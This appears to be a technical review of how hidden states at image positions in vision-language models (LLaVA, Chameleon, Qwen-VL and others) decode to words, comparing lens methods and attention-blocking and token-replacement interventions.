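A further control would be to pass the visual tokens through a language model with random weights and train translators to predict the real model's final readouts from the random model's states. If these translators worked as well as the originals, the originals' success would show only that the information survives processing, not that the trained layers represent it as words. At the projector output, before any language model layer has run, the equivalent control is a projector with random weights. Neither study reports such a test, so the claim about a change of basis remains untested.

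*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill et al., 2026) tested a similar idea for words by fitting the best affine map from one language model's word embeddings to another's, using the vocabulary items they share. If the two sets of embeddings differed only by a change of basis, the map would leave almost no error. For maps from the Kimi family to the Qwen3 family, the squared error on validation data was 77 to 89% of the embeddings' total squared length. Fitting an affine map from projector outputs to final states and measuring its error in the same way would show how much of a visual token's processing such a map can reproduce.

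### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the trained translator with a matrix computed from the model's own derivatives. It was designed for text models, and Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended it to images. The Jacobian $\partial h_q^{L} / \partial h_p^{\ell}$ is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the state at position $p$ and layer $\ell$ on the final state at position $q$. The text version adds up these effects over all later positions, including $p$ itself, and averages over positions and many prompts $x$:

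$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,p}\Big[\sum_{q\ge p} \frac{\partial h_q^{L}}{\partial h_p^{\ell}}\Big], \qquad \text{readout} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves the state's typical effect on later output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the matrix in the other direction, giving each word the vector $v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$, where $u_w$ is the word's readout vector. On average, a small step along $v_w$ raises the word's score more than an equally small step in any other direction.

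For images, the Jacobian lens has an advantage over the tuned lens because it can measure how an image position affects the text that follows, where the training loss applies. A tuned lens learns from the final state at the same image position, which the training loss never covered. Huang and Wang count only the effects on text positions, so a poor final readout at the image position doesn't matter.

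Huang and Wang also changed the averaging, because image tokens would otherwise dominate it. In an input with 576 image tokens, 40 text tokens and 24 formatting tokens, an ordinary average would give the image tokens 90% of the weight. They instead average within each of the three groups first and then give the groups equal weight.

Even so, the same uninformative words ranked near the top for different pictures. Huang and Wang attribute this to a large component that image states share, so they subtract the average state of a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens. The same component causes the stray commas in logit lens output, and allowing for the effect of later layers evidently doesn't remove it.

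The method assumes that small changes predict large ones. Suppose the score for "dog" depends on a feature $x$ through a steep curve, $1/(1 + e^{-10x})$. Moving $x$ from 1 to $-1$ lowers the score from almost 1 to almost 0, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only about 0.0005, which suggests that the feature hardly matters. At $x = 0$, the slope is 2.5. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which estimates a single matrix mapping visual tokens to the answer for a given question, found that such step-like behaviour makes the estimates noisy.

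Lee and colleagues used a Jacobian lens on a much larger system. They connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a projector of 50 million parameters. On a photograph of a dog on grass, they checked whether "dog" or "grass" scored higher at each patch. With the plain logit lens, "dog" began to score higher at the dog's patches only in the middle of the 78 layers. With the Jacobian lens, it scored higher there from layer 12, while "grass" still scored higher at 70 to 90% of the grass patches.

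They conclude that the concepts come from the projector and that the language model only translates them into its vocabulary. The Jacobian lens can't establish this, because its matrix includes the effect of the later layers. If layer 12 contained only the shape of a snout and layer 40 turned that shape into "dog", the lens could still return "dog" at layer 12. The derivative of the "dog" score can be computed even with respect to the pixels, before any model has processed them. The test is also limited to a closed list of two words.

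A linear classifier provides better evidence. It separated object patches from background patches in the projector's output with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers together raised the AUC by at most 0.03, so a linear map could already extract this information before the first layer. The cosine between the average image and text vectors was only 0.02 at that point, so content can be easy to decode even where images and text are far apart. But telling an object from its background is easier than naming it, since colour alone would almost be enough to separate a brown dog from a green lawn.

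### Training the model to be decodable

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki changed the model to suit the readout instead of training a translator. Their Logit Lens Loss is a training term that rewards an object's patches for decoding to the object's name. They fine-tuned the language model's layers but kept the unembedding frozen, so training had to move the hidden states towards the unembedding's word vectors.

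To measure the effect, they turned the lens's map for a described object into an outline and compared it with the true one on RefCOCO, a dataset of objects with short descriptions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the overlap was 63.2% before fine-tuning, 65.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71.2% with the added loss. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 59.4%, 61.2% and 67.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning also used the objects' bounding boxes, which the model had to write out as coordinates, so the further improvement comes from applying the loss at the image positions and not just from having the boxes.

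The models also made fewer mistakes about which objects a picture contains. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.8% before fine-tuning, 90.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93.9% with the added loss. The extra annotation may explain part of the difference between the two fine-tuned versions, because the ordinary one learned only from the questions and answers. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained on RefCOCO instead, the POPE scores were 86.3% without the loss and 87.9% with it. On two general question-answering benchmarks, the loss added no more than 0.3 points.

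The loss worked best at the last layer, where it gave 93.9% on POPE, compared with 91.4% at layers 13 to 16 and 90.9% at the top four layers. No text position can use the final state at an image position, but the gradient also passes back through the earlier layers, which produce the states that text positions do use. The maps and the answers can therefore improve together even if the model never uses the words in the map.

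Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also tested the fine-tuned models on object categories not in the training data. The models had to give the coordinates of an object's centre, and the added loss reduced the median error from 12.95 to 9.21 pixels for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 6.95 to 6.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So some of what the models learned about location carried over to new kinds of object. The test scored coordinates the models wrote as text, so it doesn't show whether the patches of an unfamiliar object would decode to its name.

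## Adapter-based and early-fusion models compared

Almost all the readings so far come from adapter-based models, whose training puts no loss on the unembedding's output at image positions. Chameleon, an early-fusion model that Meta introduced in 2024, represents an image as a series of vocabulary items, and its training does put a loss on the predictions at image positions. Object names are much harder to find with the logit lens at Chameleon's image positions.

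### Images as vocabulary items

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the two designs with formulas. In simplified form, they are

$$\text{adapter-based: } \mathrm{LLM}\big(P(E(\text{image})),\, \text{text}\big), \qquad \text{early fusion: } \mathrm{Transformer}\big(T(\text{image}),\, T(\text{text})\big).$$

$E$ is the vision encoder, $P$ the projector, and $T$ a tokenizer that turns both kinds of input into items of one sequence.

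Chameleon's image tokenizer converts a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes, according to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on the model. Each code identifies an entry in a learned codebook. The 8,192 possible codes share a vocabulary with the text tokens and make up an eighth of its 65,536 items. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) adds that the network largely follows the design of Llama-2, but Meta trained it from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. To produce an image, Chameleon generates 1,024 codes, and a separate decoder turns them into pixels.

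Each code is one of 8,192, so it carries at most 13 bits, and the whole picture enters the model as no more than 1.7 kilobytes. Two patches with the same code enter as the same vector, even if one shows a dog and the other a carpet. The model can tell them apart only by their position and surroundings.

Chameleon's visual tokens are literally in vocabulary space by design. Each one starts as a row of the embedding matrix, so the embedding lens would return the patch's own code with a cosine similarity of 1. But that code isn't a word, and nothing in the design places its embedding near a word's embedding.

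### A trained prediction at every patch

Chameleon learns to predict the next item throughout the sequence:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{image and text}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

At a patch that shows a dog's ear, the correct output is the code of the next patch, so ranking "dog" first in the final layer would increase the loss. A plain logit lens should therefore return image codes in the late layers of a well-trained model, even if the model has recognised the dog.

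This objective also favors separating image states from text states. Non-image items make up seven-eighths of the vocabulary, so they would get 87.5% of the probability if all items had equal scores. Reducing that to 0.1% requires the image codes to score about $\ln(7 \times 999) \approx 8.9$ higher than the other items. A component shared by all image states can do this by raising the codes' scores and lowering the words' scores.

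One can remove the image codes from the lens and compare only words. Suppose that "dog" has a probability of 0.006% at a patch, "sofa" 0.003% and "the" 0.001%, and that image codes make up the rest. Among these three words, "dog" then gets 60%, which looks like a strong prediction even though the model's probability that "dog" comes next is only 0.006%.

Training has little influence on the order of the words. If $z_w$ is the score of a word $w$ at a position where the correct answer is an image code, the gradient of the loss at that position is

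$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w} = p(w).$$

Once all words are improbable, this gradient is close to zero for each of them. The small gradient that remains pushes the most probable words down the most, which makes "dog" slightly less likely to stand out. In LLaVA, the gradient is exactly zero at image positions.

The state can still encode that the patch shows a dog, because this helps predict the next code and any text that follows. But this information doesn't have to lie along the unembedding direction for "dog".

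### Object labels in LLaVA and Chameleon

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. They argue that language models represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether they are English, Chinese, code or pictures, and that this shared space can be partly decoded into English words.

They used COCO photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the objects, and gave each patch the label of any object or surface that covered more than half of its pixels. At each layer, they compared the average lens probability of the patch's own label with that of a random category. In LLaVA, the patch's own label had a far higher probability than the random category, whose probability was near zero. In Chameleon, the patch's own label had a higher probability at only one middle layer, and the difference there wasn't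 statistically significant.

A coarser test worked on both models. Wu and colleagues summed the lens probabilities of the nouns in a picture's caption and averaged the sum over all patches. Nouns from the matching caption scored higher than nouns from an unrelated one. Chameleon's image positions therefore hold some word-related information about the picture as a whole, even if the lens doesn't give the right label at the right patch.

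Each state predicts the next patch, but this probably does not explain the difference between the models. A patch and its right-hand neighbour usually show the same thing, so most labels would still be correct if the lens output described the neighbour instead.

Competition from the image codes is a better candidate explanation. Wu and colleagues compared raw probabilities and don't mention removing the codes. If the codes take nearly all the probability, the right label and a random one both score close to zero, and a real difference between them is hard to detect. The caption test would have the same problem, but it adds up the scores of several nouns and doesn't require them to appear at a particular patch. Repeating the label test with words alone would show how much the codes matter.

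Chameleon's vocabulary also includes image codes, which allow a test that LLaVA's vocabulary doesn't. Wu and colleagues found that when Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself between about layers 17 and 31. They left out the equivalent test for images because many multimodal models have no vocabulary items for images. In Chameleon, one could check whether "dog" scores higher than the correct next image code in the middle layers.

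### Steering with colour words

Although the lens finds few object labels in Chameleon, English words at image positions can change its answers. Wu and colleagues gave the model pictures made of two plain colours chosen from red, green, blue and black. At the patches of one colour, they replaced the hidden states from some layer onwards with

$$u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}},$$

where each $u$ is the unembedding vector of a colour word. They then asked which two colours were in the picture. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the new colour and the one they had left alone. With the best starting layer, this worked in more than 80% of 48 cases.

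The two results are compatible because the lens tests whether Chameleon's ordinary image states contain a word's direction, while steering tests whether the model responds when that direction is added.

A two-dimensional example shows how the results can differ. Suppose a real green patch has the state $(1, 0)$ and the word "green" has the unembedding vector $(0, 1)$. Their dot product is 0, so the lens does not detect "green" at the patch. Suppose also that a later text position measures how green a state is by its dot product with $(1, 1)$. The real patch and the inserted word both give 1, so the model answers "green" in either case.

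Such a response is plausible because text positions use the same attention weights to draw on earlier words and earlier image patches. Inserting the vector for "green" may therefore have much the same effect as writing "green" in the prompt. Wu and colleagues required the answer to include the second colour, to rule out the model just repeating the inserted word. But a model could still combine a word it treats as text with a colour it gets from the picture.

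An input with the inserted vector differs in several ways from a prompt that is half text and half picture. For instance, the vector appears at every patch and stays the same from layer to layer. These differences make the input unusual, but they don't show that the model processes the vector as something visual.

The steering result is therefore good evidence that Chameleon can use word vectors at image positions, but weak evidence that it normally does. Removing the direction for "green" from the states of real green patches would test whether it does. If Chameleon could still name the colour, its answer wouldn't depend on that direction.

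### Image and text states in separate regions

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares Chameleon with Emu3, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U. Like Chameleon, Emu3 was trained from scratch on image codes and text. Its released versions specialise in either generating or understanding images, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned one to do both. The other four models build on existing language models.

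Across 10,000 image-caption pairs, the median cosine similarity between image and text hidden states stayed below 0.10 at every layer in both the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Chameleon, so the two were nearly at right angles. In Emu3, the median started at about 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5, and Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U followed the same pattern.

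Serra and colleagues also grouped the states into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the division into images and text:

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(\text{modality} \mid \text{cluster})}{H(\text{modality})}.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 1 if every cluster contains only images or only text, and 0 if the clusters give no information about modality. The score was 1 at every layer in Chameleon and Emu3, but in LLaVA-OneVision it fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the late layers.

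A score of 0.6 is still far from complete mixing. With equal numbers of image and text states, it would result if every cluster were about 92% one kind, or if 40% of the states lay in evenly mixed clusters and the rest in pure ones.

Training on image codes should produce the separation seen in Chameleon and Emu3, since a component shared across image positions is an easy way to keep words out of the predictions there. But this component leaves the differences between patches unchanged, so neither measurement is enough to explain why the lens finds so few labels.

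### The end-of-image marker

Text positions still need information about the picture, and in Chameleon much of it passes through a single token, the special marker that follows the last image code. Causal attention lets this marker draw on the whole picture. It is also the first position after the picture where the next token can be text, so training at that position favors information that helps predict words.

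Serra and colleagues showed the models 10,000 photographs of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by the start of a sentence naming the animal. At each position, they took each picture's hidden state, found the 30 pictures with the most similar states, and counted how many showed the same kind of animal. The share rose above 40% at Chameleon-7B's marker and above 25% at Emu3's, compared with about 1% by chance.

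At ordinary image positions in these two models, the share rose in the early layers and gradually fell after layer 10, while in LLaVA-OneVision it stayed above 40% at every layer. The decline is another possible reason the lens failed on Chameleon. The lens usually works best in late layers, and by then information about the object may have faded from the image positions or become small relative to other differences between their states.

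To find out which positions the models need, Serra and colleagues blocked attention from text to the marker, or from text to all the image tokens before it. The table shows scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, and on COCO captions (measured with CIDEr). The researchers don't report the second test for Chameleon-34B.

| Model | Questions: normal | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions: normal | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
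|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

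Blocking the marker almost completely destroyed Chameleon's captions and had little effect on the four models built from existing language models. Those models' captions broke down when text positions couldn't attend to the ordinary image tokens.

The evidence for Emu3 is more mixed. Serra and colleagues write that in both Chameleon and Emu3, blocking the marker does more damage than blocking all the image tokens. That holds for captions, but on the questions, Emu3's performance dropped more when they blocked the image tokens. Questions are often about details, which a single token may not be able to hold.

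Chameleon-7B's captions also got worse without the ordinary image tokens, falling from 0.48 to 0.27. Much of this drop may come from the last image token, since blocking it alone lowered the score to 0.32. That token receives 66 to 86% of the attention from text to the image in the middle and late layers, yet its state contains almost no information about the kind of animal. Blocking a token that receives so much attention could disrupt the model even if the token contains no useful information.

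The scores of 0.00 for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus also call for some caution, because a model given only the question could guess some answers correctly, for example on yes-or-no questions. A score of zero suggests that the blocking did more than hide the image.

Serra and colleagues found more specific evidence by taking the marker's state from a picture of one animal and inserting it while the model processed a picture of another. Chameleon then favoured the inserted animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%. The same swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

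The marker would therefore be the obvious place in Chameleon to look for object names with the logit lens. Serra and colleagues didn't apply the lens, so we don't know whether the marker's state decodes to words or holds the information in some other form.

### Scratch training, image codes and image generation

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from LLaVA in at least three ways: they were trained from scratch on images and text, they represent images as low-level codes, and they generate images. Serra and colleagues suggest that all three contribute to the separation and to the role of the marker. Low-level codes describe local appearance, such as texture, instead of objects, so they are further from words. Serra and colleagues' group of "native" models has all three properties by definition, so comparing the groups can't show which property matters.

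| Models | Built on a text-only language model | Form of the input image | Generate images | Main route from image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | No | Low-level codes | Yes | The marker, less clearly in Emu3 |
| VILA-U | Yes | Codes with CLIP-based features | Yes | Many image tokens |
| Janus | Yes | Continuous SigLIP features | Yes | Many image tokens |
| LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral | Yes | Continuous features | No | Many image tokens |

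VILA-U is the most useful comparison because it uses discrete codes and generates images, yet behaves like LLaVA-OneVision. So discrete codes and image generation together are not enough to produce the separation. Janus also shows that image generation isn't enough, but it is a weaker test because it uses separate pathways for understanding and generating images.

VILA-U and Janus were not trained from scratch and do not use low-level codes, so they cannot show which of the two makes the difference. Liquid, another existing model, could help. It is a language model that was later trained on images and generates them by predicting codes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* describes feeding it images through Chameleon's image tokenizer. If Liquid's image and text states mixed like LLaVA-OneVision's, training from scratch would be the likely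 cause of Chameleon's separation. If they stayed apart, low-level codes would be enough to cause the separation in a model that also predicts those codes.

Isolating the effect of image prediction would require a model trained from scratch on the same image codes, with a loss only on the text. Its vocabulary and training history would match Chameleon's, but nothing would push word scores down at image positions. Serra and colleagues tested no such model.

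Fine-tuning can reduce the reliance on the marker. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking attention to the marker. Afterward, the models did nearly as well with the marker blocked as they normally do. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data didn't have this effect. A model trained from scratch on low-level codes can therefore pass information through many image tokens if training requires it. Serra and colleagues don't report whether the image and text states also moved closer together.

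### A direction that matters for text-only problems

The difference between image and text states also affects Chameleon when there is no picture. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* takes the average text vector $\mu_{\text{text}}$ and the average image vector $\mu_{\text{image}}$, computes the direction between them, and removes it from the hidden states while the model solves written problems:

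$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}\rVert}, \qquad h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

For Chameleon-7B, the researchers computed $v$ from the embedding matrix. Removing $v$ at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on problems about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. Removing random directions didn't produce a comparable difference between the two kinds of problem.

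The same method failed at first on the larger Chameleon. The researchers then computed the direction from hidden states in sequences with 50 real photographs. Removing this direction in layers 12 to 23 lowered accuracy on the navigation problems from 57.6% to 24.0% but hardly changed accuracy on logical expressions (55.6% to 55.2%). Removing it in layers 24 to 35 had no selective effect.

In Chameleon-7B, the direction computed from photographs also had a selective effect, although its cosine with the direction from the embedding matrix was only about 0.2 at layer 5. The difference between image and text vectors at the input therefore poorly predicts the difference a few layers later. It is better to estimate the shared offset separately at each layer before removing it and applying a lens.

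The paper describes the result as evidence that multimodal training gives models "vision-shaped" representations, which they then use for spatial problems in text. But the navigation problems have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Losing spatial ability can't by itself explain a fall to 24%, so the model must have given invalid answers or favoured the wrong one. Chameleon-7B was already below 50% on both kinds of problem before the intervention.

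To show that the effect comes from training on images, the researchers applied Chameleon-7B's direction to LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, and saw almost no change. This is a weak control because Meta trained Chameleon from scratch. Its coordinates therefore have no particular relation to LLaMA's, and a direction that matters in Chameleon may be arbitrary in LLaMA.

The intervention shows that Chameleon's answers to text problems depend on the direction, so the direction is more than a label for the modality. But this doesn't distinguish Chameleon from adapter-based models, because Qwen3-VL showed a similar dependence. The intervention also provides little evidence about whether image positions hold words, because it involved no images.

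BAGEL and Janus-Pro each use one language model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In BAGEL, removing the direction for the generation pathway lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on the control problems. Removing the direction for the understanding pathway had no such selective effect. Learning to generate images may therefore shape the shared states, but it isn't required for the effect, because Qwen3-VL shows the effect and doesn't generate images.

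### Models without published word readings

No one appears to have published logit lens, embedding lens or LatentLens results for models that take continuous image patches without a vision encoder, or for the natively multimodal models of 2026. Serra and colleagues didn't test models trained from scratch on continuous image features either.

The closest work, *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), introduces V-LENS, which turns a model's hidden states into pictures instead of words by passing them to the model's own image generator. This can show what a state might look like as a picture, but not whether the unembedding would return a fitting word at an image position.

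Several of the models that paper describes would make good test cases. Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 process text and images in one shared network, but generate images through diffusion or a related method, which gradually turns noise into a picture. Their training doesn't use the unembedding to predict the next image code. If predicting image codes this way hides object names in Chameleon, the logit lens should work better on these models.

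Poor decoding in the early layers would be harder to interpret for a model without a vision encoder. Its own layers have to do the visual processing that an encoder such as CLIP would otherwise do, so an early state may fail to decode as "dog" because the model hasn't recognised the dog yet.

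## Whether the model uses what the readouts show

A readout can return the right word from a state that no later part of the model uses. In an adapter-based model, nothing later uses the final-layer states at image positions. Later layers can also use a property of a visual token that no readout turns into a word.

Suppose the lens score for "dog" is $u\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state, and a later attention head uses only $r\cdot h$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the state changes the score by $u\cdot\delta$ and the head's input by $r\cdot\delta$. If $u$ and $r$ are at right angles, one can reduce the score to zero without affecting the head's input, or change the head's input without affecting the score. To find out which directions affect the answer, one has to change the state along them and see whether the answer changes.

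*MicroLens* (2026) tested text-only models on questions that take two steps, such as working out which state Dallas is in and then answering something about that state. "Texas" was readable at the position of "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there redirected the answer in 92 to 98% of cases. After the last position had taken up this information, "Texas" was just as readable at "Dallas", but swapping it there almost never changed the answer.

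Visual tokens outside an object can also carry information about it that the model uses. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by replacing visual tokens with ones that carried the reversed order of two coloured squares. Replacing only the tokens on the squares didn't reliably change the model's answer at any layer. Replacing whole strips of the picture, background included, showed that the order was spread over many tokens and that the model used it, which a readout applied only to the squares would not have shown.

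### Replacing the patches that show an object

In the best-known intervention on visual tokens, Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average vector before the first layer of the language model. They computed the average from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, so the replacement keeps roughly what all patches have in common and removes what is specific to each patch.

The objects covered about 2 to 4% of the picture. Neo and colleagues kept only pictures in which the model named the object correctly but failed once noise covered it, to exclude objects it could guess from the scene. They then asked the model to describe the picture, asked whether the object was in it, and, for 100 hand-picked images, asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the share of correct identifications that the model lost.

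| Visual tokens replaced (average number) | Descriptions | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| High-norm "register" tokens (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| 40 tokens with the highest gradient scores | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 random tokens | 2% | 0% | 0% |

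Information about an object is mostly at the object's position and just around it, although the encoder could have spread it anywhere. The model barely needed register tokens here, which are a few tokens with unusually large norms. Earlier research had suggested that vision encoders use these tokens to store information about the whole picture.

Neo and colleagues describe a dataset of 4,318 images, but the LLaVA-1.5 figures for the first two tests seem to come from only about 39. 71.79% is 28 out of 39, 51.28% is 20 out of 39, and every other row also matches a fraction of 39 except the random baseline, which matches a fraction of 41. With 39 images, the 72% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which is still far from the 2% for random tokens, and a second model, LLaVA-Phi, lost 83 to 96% when the researchers replaced the object and its adjacent tokens.

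The test doesn't show whether the information is in word form. Neo and colleagues made the replacement at the input, where only about 2% of an object's tokens match its label, so most of what they removed was probably not in the form of a label at that point.

### The route from the image to the answer

Neo and colleagues tested when the model reads the object's tokens by blocking attention from the last text position, where the answer begins, to chosen visual tokens. They blocked it in about ten consecutive layers at a time on the 100 open questions. In the table, 1.00 means that blocking had no effect.

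| Tokens hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position draws on the object tokens mainly in the middle to late layers, and a little on the rest of the image in the early layers. But the model kept 67% of its performance even when the last position couldn't attend to the object tokens in any layer. Replacing the same tokens at the input made it lose 87% of its correct answers. Much of the information must therefore reach the last position indirectly, through the words of the question or through other patches. Neo and colleagues ruled out one such route, the last row of visual tokens, because cutting it off from the rest of the image had no effect.

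Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found strong evidence that image information reaches the answer through the question. They had the 80-layer InternVL2-76B describe 80 COCO photographs with some of its attention to the image blocked, and compared the objects it named with those in its normal descriptions. When the description's positions couldn't attend to the image but the prompt's positions could, the F1 score was 0.4, and the model still named prominent objects using only what the prompt's positions had gathered. When the prompt's positions couldn't attend to the image, the score fell to zero, even though the description's positions still could. This complete failure may partly reflect how unusual the input is for the model.

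Kaduri and colleagues also blocked attention only from a certain layer onward. Blocking it from layer 40, halfway through the model, hardly changed the descriptions, so by then the text positions had already received most of the information they used. A word that first becomes readable at an image position after layer 40 therefore appears too late to influence the description much, though the same content may have been present earlier in a form the lens couldn't decode.

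LLaVA-1.5 seems to use its visual tokens for longer, since hiding the object in layers 21 to 31 alone still caused an 11% drop. Its best lens readings also come from around layer 25. The model therefore still uses some readable states, but the effect is small, and the blocking test doesn't show that the model uses the word rather than other information in those states.

### Deleting tokens and skipping updates

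If LLaVA-1.5 had to turn visual tokens into words before using them, it should perform worse when the language model can't fully process them. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* tests this. The researchers first deleted the sink and dead tokens from the input. They then trained new versions of the model in which either attention or the feed-forward networks left the visual tokens unchanged, and others in which visual tokens entered the language model at a later layer.

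The scores cover 12 benchmarks in four groups: general questions about images, reading text in images, locating an object from a description, and avoiding hallucinations.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Sink tokens deleted | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens deleted | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
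| As many alive tokens deleted | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Retrained, one kind of update removed | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| Retrained, the other kind removed | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Retrained, entry at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
| Retrained, entry at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Retrained, entry at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

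Deleting the dead tokens improved the model's ability to locate objects, while deleting the same number of alive tokens made it worse, so the two groups contribute differently. But the loss averaged only 2.6 points. Visual tokens overlap a great deal in content, so a small loss after deletion is weak evidence that a token was empty.

Removing one kind of update barely affected general questions or hallucinations, lowered the score on reading text by 1.5 points, and did the most damage to locating objects, where the score fell to 37.2. The researchers attribute that fall to the loss of attention between visual tokens, which would make sense for a spatial task. However, their detailed results list the same scores under the removal of feed-forward updates. One of the two tables must have its labels swapped, so it isn't clear which kind of update the model needs to locate objects.

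The researchers' conclusion that processing visual tokens inside the language model is redundant for most standard tasks is too strong. The scores come from models trained without the updates, whose projectors could learn to compensate, so the standard model may still rely on the updates. The tests also removed only one kind of update at a time, and the other kind could still have moved visual tokens towards words. A test without retraining left the average at 52.8, but it skipped only the second layer's feed-forward update, at all visual tokens except the sinks.

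Still, the results make it less likely that LLaVA-1.5 needs a long, gradual conversion into words to answer ordinary questions. Applying the logit lens to the retrained models would be more informative. If the words disappeared from the late layers while the scores on general questions stayed the same, the model would not need those words to answer such questions.

### Wrong answers despite readable evidence

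A model can answer wrongly even when the right answer is readable from its visual tokens. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman and colleagues used about 6,000 photographs to sort the wrong answers of LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B into errors of perception, where the visual tokens lack the right answer, and errors of use, where they contain it.

Their probe, VELens, applies the unembedding to the visual tokens inside the object's bounding box. If the object is red, the score at token $i$ and layer $\ell$ is the share of rival colour words that rank below "red":

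$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{\text{rival words ranked below the correct word}}{\text{all rival words}}.$$

Averaging over the object's box gives one score per layer. A logistic regression, trained on annotations of which attributes each object has, combines these scores into a yes-or-no prediction of whether the object has a given attribute. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. If both probes are positive and the model still answers wrongly, the error counts as a failure to use the information.

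On held-out images, the attribute probe reached an AUC of 0.97 for colour and material and 0.91 for shape in LLaVA, and 0.94 and 0.87 in Qwen. The best combination with an object probe, which measured attention instead of word ranks, reached 0.95 and 0.91. As a further check, Veikherman and colleagues covered the object with increasing amounts of noise, and the share of LLaVA's original errors with detectable evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%.

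The estimates of 84.4% errors of use for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen depend on how often the probe gives a false positive. For the lower bound, Veikherman and colleagues add 30% noise to the object and compute

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of errors without detected evidence, original images}}{\text{share of errors without detected evidence, noisy images}} .$$

For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6%, so the published bound of 77.5% implies a denominator of about 69%. The bound therefore assumes that the probe is negative at least about 69% of the time when evidence is missing, which means a false-positive rate of at most 31%. For Qwen, the limit is 23%. The conclusion is much safer for LLaVA. If the false-positive rate were actually 60% and the probe never missed real evidence, errors of use would make up 61% of LLaVA's errors but only 25% of Qwen's.

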